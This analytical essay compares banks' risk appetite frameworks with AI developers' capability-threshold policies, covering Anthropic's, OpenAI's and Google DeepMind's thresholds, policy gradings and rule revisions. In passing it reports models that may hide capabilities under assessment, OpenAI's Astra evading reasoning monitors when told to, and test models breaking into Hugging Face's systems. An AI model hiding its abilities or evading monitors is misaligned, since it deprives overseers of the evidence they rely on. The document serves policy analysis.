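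Power criticizes this kind of risk management for following the "logic of the audit trail". An auditor can easily confirm that a board approved a statement and that staff signed a report every month, but it is much harder to confirm that anyone thought seriously about the losses. Managers therefore have a reason to work on what auditors can check, and the bank can end up maintaining an appetite statement while its traders and lenders carry on as before. Power wants directors and regulators to see appetite as the result of a continuing process within the organization that involves values as well as measurements.

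Power also argues that such frameworks neglect an organization's connections with others. Suppose ten banks each hold $2 billion of the same bonds, and each has set its limit on the assumption that it could sell them in three weeks at a small discount. Every bank is within its appetite, but if all ten sold at once, the market would have to absorb $20 billion and the discount would be far larger. Power concludes that the security these frameworks provide is limited at best and illusory at worst, and he suggests learning from business continuity management. Continuity planners have to look at an organization's connections because they ask how it would keep working if something it depends on failed.

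Marshall, Ojiako and Chipulu (2019) object to the word "appetite" in *A Futility, Perversity and Jeopardy Critique of 'Risk Appetite'*, because people have appetites for rewards and only put up with risk to get them. A manager who can earn the same return at lower risk should do so, but might choose the riskier option after hearing that the bank wants a bigger risk appetite. They also warn that people may respond to a limit by taking risks it doesn't cover, much as some drivers speed up when their cars become safer. Their argument is theoretical, but Lehman's executives did buy large amounts of property and private equity that the firm's regular stress tests left out.

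In Tapestry Networks' *Enabling more effective risk appetite frameworks* (2013), a chief risk officer says, "I still don’t think there is agreement across the industry" on what a risk appetite statement or framework is. The Financial Stability Board published its definitions two months later. Shared definitions address that complaint, but they don't ensure that banks stay within their limits.

#### Replies to the critique

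On the whole, the Credit Suisse case supports Power's criticism, though defenders can say that an audit trail lets outsiders catch neglect. Investigators could reconstruct what happened at Lehman and Credit Suisse because both firms kept detailed records, but they did so only after the losses. Credit Suisse's internal auditors had counted the bank's old, unresolved breaches five months before Archegos defaulted. The bank therefore had a chance to avoid the loss, but it didn't act in time.

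Another reply is that Power was criticizing the frameworks of 2009 and that standards have since improved. The Financial Stability Board's Principles recommend links to pay and culture and real debate among directors, which is close to what Power wanted. But the 2013 review found that few firms had connected risk objectives to their staff's performance, and the ECB found weak debate at most of its banks in 2015. By then, supervisors' expectations had changed more than banks' behavior.

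Defenders have a better answer on the connections between banks. No bank can see all its competitors' positions, so it can't calculate what would happen if they all sold together. Supervisors collect data from many banks, so they are better placed to do it. A bank can still limit its own exposure without knowing everyone else's, as Credit Suisse could have done with Archegos. In giving this answer, defenders concede that a bank can stay within its risk appetite and still fail.

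Despite their criticism, Marshall and colleagues regard risk appetite as a valuable tool that needs more work. The board committee that refused to raise its firm's VaR limit during the crisis is an example of what the tool can do, but it is only an anecdote.

An auditor can investigate whether Power's description fits a particular bank. The best evidence is what happened the last time the bank lowered a limit. Suppose the board cut the ceiling on property loans from $15 billion to $13.3 billion when the bank had $14 billion of them. If the loans fell to $13.3 billion over the next year while the bank's other lending kept growing, the limit probably caused the reduction. If the CRO granted one exception after another until the board put the ceiling back up, Power's description fits.

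## How AI developers' capability thresholds compare

The companies that build the most advanced AI models have adopted policies that resemble a bank's risk appetite framework. A capability-threshold policy names abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and ties each one to tests, safeguards and a decision about whether to go ahead. Twelve developers have published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.)

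### One threshold in detail

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets four thresholds in the ninth version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and a third concerns models with enough access and independence to carry out serious sabotage. The fourth concerns automated research and is the easiest to follow because it includes a number. Anthropic fears that AI able to do AI research could speed up progress so much that the other dangers develop very quickly.

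The company considers this threshold met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). In the second, AI capabilities improve, or the company expects them to improve, twice as fast as it has seen or would expect without much help from AI. The second case also requires that automation plausibly explains much of the doubling and that the trend looks likely to accelerate further.

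Doubling the pace means fitting two normal years of progress into one. In the policy's example, computing power triples in a normal year and methods get three times as much out of it, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that pace would require a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in a year. If computing power still only tripled, methods would have to improve 27-fold. If a company's AI doubled only the pace of improvement in methods, the total gain would be 3 × 9, or 27-fold, which is one and a half times the normal pace and below the threshold.

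No single test determines whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, and the company writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will be decisive. Its staff weigh test results and other evidence in a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. In February 2026, Anthropic conceded that it had to rely on assessments "more subjective than we would like" to rule out having crossed an earlier version of the threshold (Anthropic, 2026).

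Above the threshold, Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development work and search the logs for threats, carry out ambitious security research, and systematically test how its models behave. It also plans to make its own staff better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic recommends a more demanding standard for the whole industry but doesn't commit to meeting it alone. Under that standard, a developer would have to argue convincingly that even a hostile government's hackers, or a malicious employee with full access, couldn't use its model to make a catastrophe significantly more likely.

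The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company determined in November 2026 that it had met the automated research threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

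The other two leading developers have similar thresholds, but with different numbers or none. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three categories of dangerous ability, and OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach in May 2026. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, quote one of its thresholds for self-improving AI. This threshold is an improvement like that from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3, in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a threshold for AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", with no figure. If AI tripled the pace of progress, Anthropic would have crossed its threshold, OpenAI would not have crossed the self-improvement threshold quoted here, and Google DeepMind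 could argue either way.

### The parts side by side

| Part of a bank's framework | Nearest counterpart at the three developers | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Risk capacity | None | Nobody has calculated how much harm society could absorb |
| Risk appetite | Phrases such as "acceptable level" of risk | No maximum that an outsider could check |
| Risk limit | Capability threshold | Crossing it calls for safeguards, and the ability remains |
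| Early-warning level | Google DeepMind's alert thresholds | Fairly close |
| Measurement | Capability tests and Anthropic's Risk Reports | Results need much more interpretation |
| Independent risk officer | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | The officer also approves releases |
| Board approval | Anthropic's board approves the policy, and a committee of OpenAI's board oversees decisions | Executives make most decisions about particular models |
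| Escalation | Reports to executives, boards and sometimes governments | Fewer fixed steps for getting back below a line |

AI developers set capability thresholds in advance and compare measurements with them, as banks do with risk limits. But a trading desk that breaches its limit has to cut its position or get an exception, while a developer whose model crosses a threshold adds protections around the model. A closer banking equivalent is a rule that any loan above $100 million needs collateral.

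Early-warning levels work in much the same way in both industries. Google DeepMind designs its alert thresholds to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If the critical level is a score of 70 on some test and scores rise by up to 10 points between assessments, the alert must come at 60 or lower. A property lender needs a warning well before its ceiling for the same reason. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company may also respond by changing the threshold, if it judges that the risks are acceptable and the critical level is still distant. That makes sense if the test was too easy, but banks have also changed thresholds to remove warnings, so the reason for each change matters.

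In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a second, lower type of threshold, called "tracked" levels, for abilities that could cause significant but not severe harm. The company applies lighter protections to models that reach these levels.

#### Measuring an ability

A bank's staff can settle whether an estimated loss of $63.8 million exceeds a limit of $60 million, even if they argue about the estimate. It can be harder to tell whether an AI model has crossed a capability threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), reviewers with extensive non-public data agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July 2026 models were low. They also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which is a rather weak answer given how much data they had.

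Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is the closest equivalent to a statement of a bank's risk profile. Its headings describe hidden and severe misalignment (a model pursuing harmful goals of its own) as "very unlikely" and the expected harm from known misalignment as "low". Such ratings can reflect careful work, but readers can't add them up or tell whether "low" meant the same in August as it did in February.

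AI developers also have a measurement problem that banks don't, because an advanced model, unlike a bond, might behave differently when it is being assessed and hide what it can do. Anthropic warns that once AI automates research, models might also produce much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments, which could make key evidence suspect. A developer that relies on a model to help judge its own safety has a worse conflict of interest than a bank whose risk analysts work for the trading desk.

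#### Who can refuse

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant development and deployment decisions, proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, and receives reports of violations. In a bank, the role would combine some of the work of a business head, the CRO and a compliance officer. Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officer belongs among the people making decisions or the people challenging them. The policy doesn't cover the officer's pay or reporting line, which bank supervisors regard as central to independence. Complaints about the officer do go to at least one board member.

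At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on each model's abilities and safeguards and makes recommendations. But Stelling and colleagues found that executives can decide without the group. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Google DeepMind assigns approval to "the appropriate governance function" without naming that body, so an outsider can't tell whether the people who approve a release also have a stake in it.

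Anthropic's board approves the policy but is usually only informed of the decisions made under it. Similarly, a bank's directors approve its risk appetite without voting on every loan. But a developer releases only a few leading models a year, and each release is more like a large acquisition than a loan, so a board could reasonably want to vote on them.

The developers' escalation rules are also looser than the bank's. Anthropic has to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed. Google DeepMind "aims" to share information with governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. Neither policy has a schedule like the bank's for bringing a trading desk from $950 million back to $800 million, partly because a developer can't reduce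 a model's ability week by week.

### An appetite or a trigger?

Suppose two developers each have a model that, without safeguards, would add a 1-in-1,000 chance a year of a catastrophic attack. Both find that their model has crossed the capability threshold and add safeguards, which eliminate 90 percent of the risk at one company and 99 percent at the other. The remaining annual chance is 1 in 10,000 at the first company and 1 in 100,000 at the second. Both have responded to the threshold, but it doesn't define how much remaining risk is acceptable.

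A capability threshold is therefore mainly a trigger for safeguards. A developer's risk appetite lies in the standard those safeguards must meet, which developers describe in words. Google DeepMind requires protections that bring the remaining risk to an "acceptable level" and are proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". Anthropic's standard for the industry is a strong argument that users won't become "significantly" more likely to cause a catastrophe. These phrases have the same weakness as a bank's "low appetite" for compliance breaches, because two sensible executives could reasonably read them differently.

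The thresholds express part of a risk appetite. Google DeepMind deems any model below all its thresholds acceptable for further development and release, so the thresholds determine how much capability it will accept without special protections. Some developers also define the harm they want to prevent. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's policy on misuse sets the limit at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Neither company states what probability of such harm it would accept.

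Anthropic comes closest to discussing the remaining risk directly. In its Risk Reports, it must assess the risk left after safeguards, acknowledge when that risk is significant in absolute terms, and explain whether the benefits justify it. A bank that did only this would publish its risk profile and a good argument for it, but would set no limit. Its directors would find the information useful but couldn't say in advance how much risk would be too much.

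#### Risk compared with competitors

Developers can also accept a risk because other companies already impose it. Google DeepMind may consider whether other public models are similarly capable and less well protected, in which case releasing its own model adds little risk. This argument can be correct for each company even when the combined risk is too high. If five developers each add a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe a year, the total is about 5 in 1,000, and each can truthfully argue that stopping alone would leave four fifths of the risk. Michael Power criticized bank frameworks for similarly overlooking connections between firms.

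The reason to compare developers' thresholds is that a cautious company may achieve little by stopping alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument is partly self-serving, since Anthropic wants to keep building, but it isn't obviously wrong. A developer that stops is still exposed to its competitors' models, whereas a bank that turns down a reckless loan at least keeps it off its own books.

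Anthropic restricts its use of the argument. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a Risk Report if comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that crosses the automated research threshold, it promises to delay development and release as needed to contain catastrophic risk. If all its competitors at that level have strong protections, it promises to wait until it can match them. These promises depend on knowing what competitors are doing, and the company admits it often won't have enough information.

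### Twelve policies graded

Stelling and colleagues, who work or worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded twelve published policies against 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups. One researcher scored the criteria for identifying, analyzing and treating risk, and a second scored governance. Two others reviewed the results. A practice scored 0 percent if the policy didn't mention it, 50 percent if it was moderately developed, and 100 percent if it was exemplary. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider".

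| | Lowest score | Median | Highest score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 8% | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| Risk identification | 7% | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 5% | 17% | 28% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 5% | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 7% | 20% | 49% | 75% |

Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and OpenAI scored 33 percent. Google DeepMind scored 20 percent, and Cohere scored lowest, with 8 percent. The final column shows what a company could have scored by copying the best answer to each criterion from among the twelve companies.

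Developers could improve their governance fairly easily, because most of the practices the graders wanted already exist somewhere in the industry. Only three of the twelve developers had any meaningful oversight by a board committee or similar body, only one had a formal risk committee of managers, and only Anthropic had something close to a dedicated risk executive. A company could copy all of these from a bank within a year. Risk analysis looks harder to improve. Even the developers' best practices combined scored only 28 percent in that area, which suggests that some of the necessary methods don't exist yet.

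The AI developers' policies were weakest on the acceptable level of risk. None stated a risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, and almost none described asking outsiders what the tolerance should be. None showed convincingly that the safeguards required at a threshold would keep the remaining risk below a stated level.

The researchers graded written commitments, so a score of 34 percent doesn't mean that a company does a third of what it should. A careless company that promised a lot could outscore a careful one with a terse policy. The researchers also checked whether each policy described a process, but not whether the process was good, so a threshold set far too high could still earn full marks. Other graders have ranked the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which also looks at what developers do, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, while Stelling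 and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead.

The criteria came from SaferAI's proposal for managing AI risk, so the scores partly reflect how closely each company agrees with SaferAI. SaferAI had also helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that ranked third. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for all 780 scores, so anyone can check for favoritism. G42's governance score is 38 percent in the results section and 42 percent in the discussion, so small gaps between companies probably mean little.

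The grades are also out of date for two of the three leading developers, since Anthropic has replaced version 2.2 of its policy and Google DeepMind has replaced version 3.0, the versions that were graded. No bank was graded on the same test. UBS doesn't publish the minimum capital ratio its board wants to keep after a stress, so a grader who saw only its public documents would probably mark it down for not stating its risk appetite.

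### Starting from a tolerance

The proposal behind those criteria, which Campos and colleagues published in 2025, would have developers start as banks do, by setting a risk tolerance. As Stelling and colleagues summarize it, a developer states that tolerance as a probability and severity of harm. It then chooses a key risk indicator, which is a measurable sign of danger, and a key control indicator, which is a measurable sign that the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own. If the safeguards can't meet that threshold, the developer stops development or deployment until they can.

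Suppose a developer will accept at most a 1-in-100,000 chance a year that its model helps someone carry out an attack that kills a thousand people. Its analysts study how such an attack could happen and estimate that an unprotected model able to solve 60 percent of a set of laboratory problems would raise the chance to 1 in 1,000, so the safeguards must cut the risk by a factor of 100. The developer sets the risk indicator at 50 percent of the problems, to leave a margin, and the control indicator at no more than one success per hundred skilled attackers.

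The control indicator needs to count attackers rather than attempts. If a filter blocks 99 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries a hundred times has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

A bank reasons the same way when it converts a stress limit into a ceiling on property loans, but it can check its loss rate against years of defaults. Nobody has comparable data for the developer's equivalent, the 1-in-1,000 estimate. If the true figure were 1 in 100, the remaining risk would be ten times the tolerance while both indicators looked fine. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists the lack of clear methods for defining acceptable risk and for linking capabilities to it as a current limitation of these policies.

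The better argument for the proposal is that a stated risk tolerance makes it harder for a developer to loosen its policy unnoticed. Without one, the developer implicitly chooses how much risk to accept whenever it decides that a set of safeguards is enough, and outsiders have no stated level to compare its next decision with. Even a poor estimate would be visible, so critics could challenge it.

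Developers might also borrow the less ambitious version that banks use, a stress-loss appetite, which sets a maximum loss for a specified event and so doesn't require a probability. A developer could specify an attacker, say five biology graduates with six months and $100,000, and set a maximum for how much further they may get with the model than without it. It could test that with volunteers on harmless tasks of similar difficulty. The test wouldn't show how many such groups exist, but the maximum would give directors a definite standard to approve.

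#### What European and American rules add

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, makes some of this a formal commitment. Developers of the most advanced models can sign it to help show compliance with the EU's AI Act. For the main risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model hasn't reached. It must also explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, justify that method, and leave a safety margin. It should go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable.

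The Code lets developers decide what level of risk is acceptable. Bank boards also set their own risk appetite, but regulators separately set the capital a bank must keep, which limits how much risk the board can choose. The Code sets no comparable limit. Its governance provisions are closer to those in banking. They describe a board-level body that oversees the risks, managers who own them, and an executive, such as a chief risk officer, who monitors them without also running research or products.

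According to Stelling and colleagues, California requires large AI developers to publish their policies and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. By comparison, Britain fined Credit Suisse £87 million for its handling of Archegos. Fining developers for breaking their own policies also gives lawyers a reason to replace "will" with "may" in them. Bank lawyers have a similar worry that written risk tolerances could be used in court.

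### Where the comparison breaks down

Banks can add up their losses because they measure them in dollars. An AI developer can't sensibly add a small chance of an epidemic to a somewhat larger chance of a wave of cyberattacks, so it can't divide one overall risk appetite among its models or types of risk. Banks have the same difficulty with misconduct and reputational damage, where their frameworks work least well. Their experience with those risks is a better guide to what AI developers should expect than their experience with bonds.

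AI developers also have little historical data for judging their thresholds. The first capability-threshold policy dates from September 2023. Even if the chance of a catastrophe had been 30 percent in each of the following three years, there would have been a 34 percent chance of seeing none. Three years without a catastrophe are therefore very weak evidence that the thresholds are in the right place. A bank's worst crises are rare too, but its staff can learn from thousands of ordinary defaults.

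A bank that has bought too many bonds can sell them over a few weeks. An AI developer can't gradually reduce a model's capability like this, although it can keep the model to itself, restrict who uses it or add filters. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that in late November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of its new advanced models. The pause resembles a bank refusing to make new loans, which is valuable but does nothing about existing ones. If thieves copy a model, or its developer publishes the files that make it work, nobody can recall the copies.

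The best time for a bank to enforce a limit is before a trade. The equivalent for an AI developer would be before or during training, because a dangerous model is worth stealing as soon as it exists. But traders know the size of an order in advance, while developers often have to test a model to learn what it can do. Developers therefore need wider safety margins than banks, and some current rules apply too late to provide them. Google DeepMind's policy, for example, requires the risk of misuse to be brought to an acceptable level for external release, but not for internal use or further development.

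The most important difference is who bears the losses. When the hypothetical bank loses $4 billion, its shareholders absorb the loss, and the directors who approved that risk appetite answer to them. An AI-assisted attack would mostly harm people who had no say in the developer's risk appetite and no share in its profits. The developer might face lawsuits, but it has no equivalent of the bank's $27 billion of capital to absorb losses before they reach the public.

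Banks can also hurt outsiders, as they did in 2008, so governments don't leave capital requirements to bank directors. The same reasoning supports having someone outside an AI company set at least its risk capacity, the maximum risk it may take. Anthropic accepts a version of this when it argues that third parties should ideally decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is adequate. Until third parties take on that role, a developer's board sets both its risk appetite and its risk capacity.

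### What the AI policies do better

The leading AI developers publish their capability thresholds, while banks keep most of their risk limits confidential. Australia's companies regulator had to use compulsory powers to see how seven boards handled their risk appetites, and the details of Lehman's limits became public only after it went bankrupt. Anthropic publishes a history of its policy that explains the main changes. In 2024 it also disclosed its own lapses, including evaluations that finished three days late and tests that lacked basic techniques for eliciting a model's full ability. Few banks voluntarily disclose even small lapses like these, which Anthropic judged harmless.

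The policy also requires Anthropic to share each complete Risk Report with at least 200 employees, and the company promises not to use contracts to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. In some cases, outside reviewers must see the private report and publish their disagreements. The Long-Term Benefit Trust approves these reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in the company. A bank's internal auditors, by contrast, usually report only to its board, and the public learns what they found after a disaster, as it did at Credit Suisse.

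AI developers may promise less in a public policy because they expect readers to hold them to it. Their policies are also new, and even three years after the financial crisis, effective risk appetite frameworks were not widespread among banks, which had better data and supervisors pressing them to improve. But because the AI policies are public, critics can compare the July 2026 version of a threshold with the 2023 version and ask about every difference, whereas most of Lehman's directors never realized that the method behind their risk limit had changed.

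## What AI developers do when thresholds are reached or revised

Risk limits at banks failed mainly because staff let breaches continue, as at Credit Suisse, or because executives changed a limit, model or assumption until the breach disappeared, as at Lehman and Silicon Valley Bank. AI developers have had capability thresholds only since 2023, but milder versions of both problems have already occurred. In one case, a threshold worked much as its developer had promised.

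### Anthropic's stronger safeguards in May 2025

*Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic announced on May 22, 2025 that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would have protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). All its earlier models had run under a weaker set, ASL-2. The company's policy required the stronger set if a model had reached a capability threshold, or if the company hadn't yet determined that the model was far enough below one. Anthropic didn't know whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold for helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so it acted as if the model had. A bank's risk staff should likewise treat a suspicious stress loss as if it had breached the bank's limit.

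Under ASL-3, filters check users' requests and the model's answers to block a narrow class of weapons information. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that a thief could use to run the model without the filters. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems. If the weights filled a terabyte and a thief could send out only a gigabyte an hour, the theft would take about six weeks.

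Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company started work on these protections before any of its models needed them. In February 2026, Anthropic said its policy had led it to build better filters. A company has an interest in praising its own policy, but the filters use computing power and sometimes block legitimate requests, both of which a business would rather avoid. The filters are therefore fairly good evidence that the threshold changed a decision.

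### OpenAI's first "Critical" model

OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each category of dangerous ability. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. At the time, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company hadn't yet specified those safeguards.

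In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during tests of their hacking skills. OpenAI announced on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it couldn't rule out that a different model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help.

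OpenAI paused the parts of its Astra work that didn't yet meet its new security requirements. On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that some Astra training and testing met the requirements, while a significant number of jobs remained paused. It had also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on August 28. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first announcement.

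It isn't clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule. If failing to rule out a crossing counts as one, the company should have halted all development of Astra on August 7 until it had specified a Critical standard. If only a formal finding counts, the rule first applied on September 1, by which time the new requirements already existed. On either reading, OpenAI could make the halt as short as it liked, because it wrote the standard that would end the halt. A trading desk, by contrast, ends a breach by bringing its stress loss back within $800 million, a limit its traders don't set.

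The delay still had some downside for OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always promised to act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But the threshold may explain only part of OpenAI's response. The two-week training pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, and a company in that position would probably have tightened its security even without a threshold.

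The evidence that the safeguards were sufficient came mostly from OpenAI's own tests. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would still have a 59 percent chance of getting past the refusals (1 − 0.915¹⁰), so OpenAI also relies on filters and monitoring. The monitoring works partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts, and it was becoming less reliable just as OpenAI needed it more. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to write down anything incriminating, and that it could sometimes evade the monitors when told to try.

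Who was doing the checking is also disputed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI replied that the team still existed.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its safety framework because its models are reaching thresholds that once seemed distant. OpenAI released Astra under the old framework, so the rewrite wasn't made to allow that release. In November it published safeguards for three stages: research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so.

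### Rules that changed around a test or release

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since September 2023, and OpenAI revised its own in April 2025. Several of these changes were made close in time to a missed deadline, a release or a threshold.

| Date | Rule before | Rule after | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 15, 2024 (Anthropic) | Full tests every three months | Full tests every six months | The latest tests had finished three days late |
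| March 31, 2025 (Anthropic) | Define the tests for the next safety level by the time models reach the current one | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards move up a level | Anthropic activated ASL-3 52 days later |
| April 15, 2025 (OpenAI) | No provision for rivals' releases | Safeguards may change if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | OpenAI released its o3 model the next day |
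| May 14, 2025 (Anthropic) | ASL-3 security excludes only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | It excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones | Anthropic activated ASL-3 eight days later |
| February 24, 2026 (Anthropic) | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Delays promised only in certain competitive situations | Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had called one threshold increasingly hard to rule out |
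| April 2 and July 8, 2026 (Anthropic) | AI could compress two years of progress into one | Overall progress must double and look likely to accelerate | Anthropic determined in November that it had met the threshold |

#### The late tests

The three-day delay was trivial, and Anthropic disclosed it voluntarily, but the company's response matters more. Anthropic explained that the extra days had allowed better tests, and it doubled the interval between tests so that staff wouldn't have to rush. That is a sensible reason, but testing half as often requires an earlier warning. In the earlier example, where the critical score was 70, doubling the interval would lower the warning score from 60 to 50.

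The same revision replaced a fixed sixfold safety margin with informal estimates of how much future models would improve, because Anthropic didn't think anyone could yet calculate the right size for a margin. Models still needed testing before six months had passed if their effective computing power had grown fourfold. A bank would need a strong justification for measuring its exposures half as often while also dropping its fixed early-warning level.

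#### The insider exclusion

ASL-3 security was meant to prevent the theft of a model's weights. Anthropic decided, just over a week before it had to meet the standard, that the standard didn't cover sophisticated employees. It argued that the main weapons danger came from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so excluding them from the standard barely changed the risk.

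The argument may well be right, but a single stolen copy could reach many people if the thief published it. Anthropic also doesn't explain why it noticed the problem in May rather than in March, when it last revised the policy. Silicon Valley Bank also had a technical argument for its new deposit assumptions, and a critic could reasonably conclude that Anthropic found out it couldn't meet its standard in time and changed it.

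#### OpenAI's provision for rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 revision was its first since December 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). It allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

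Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision, and of a decision to make tests for political disinformation voluntary. The last of the four conditions still allows a large drop in protection. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99 percent of attacks and a rival's stopped 90 percent, OpenAI could cut its own to 91 percent and still be more protective than the rival, although nine times as many attacks would get through. The third condition should prevent that, but OpenAI decides whether it has met it. However, OpenAI promises to announce any adjustment, which is more than Lehman gave its directors. OpenAI didn't invoke the provision in its announcements about Astra.

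### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's original policy as requiring the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its AI advanced faster than the company could follow its safety procedures. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* similarly describes the original commitment as covering both development and deployment. The October 2024 version of the policy kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

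Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The only delays it still promises depend on its competitors' positions.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments. Some concluded that such promises from AI companies are worthless, and asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic can't keep. In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic had warned that it might revise its commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones, so it hadn't promised to keep them permanently. But a reader who saw the word "pause" could easily have missed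 that warning.

Anthropic's own account provides another argument against the change. When it wrote the first policy, it recognized that one company would probably find the strongest safeguards difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and it hoped that governments would be helping by the time those safeguards were needed. It therefore already knew about the difficulty in 2026, when it responded to the lack of government help by loosening the commitment. It also admitted that it did not yet face the situation it feared, in which it would pause while others raced ahead without strong protections.

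Later events don't fit either side's account very well. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it should. In August it concluded that its most capable models didn't require a pause, provided it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. In late November, Eadicicco reported, it paused the general release of its new advanced models. OpenAI, whose framework still had a rule to halt development, continued part of the work on Astra. A voluntary pause can last as long as a promised one, but outsiders can't predict it and have no grounds to complain if it doesn't happen.

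### The case for letting developers revise

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their first thresholds before the models they were meant for existed, so some were bound to be wrong. Anthropic expected to be able to tell when a model had reached a threshold, but instead found what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". By February 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models existed by the time such studies finished.

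Some of the higher requirements may also have been impossible to meet. Anthropic cites a RAND report which concludes that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A developer that sets a limit nobody can meet is in breach from the first day, as is a bank that promises full compliance. Anthropic says it decided against defining the requirements so that they were easy to satisfy because that would have undermined the policy's purpose, and openly dropping a commitment is more honest than keeping it in name only.

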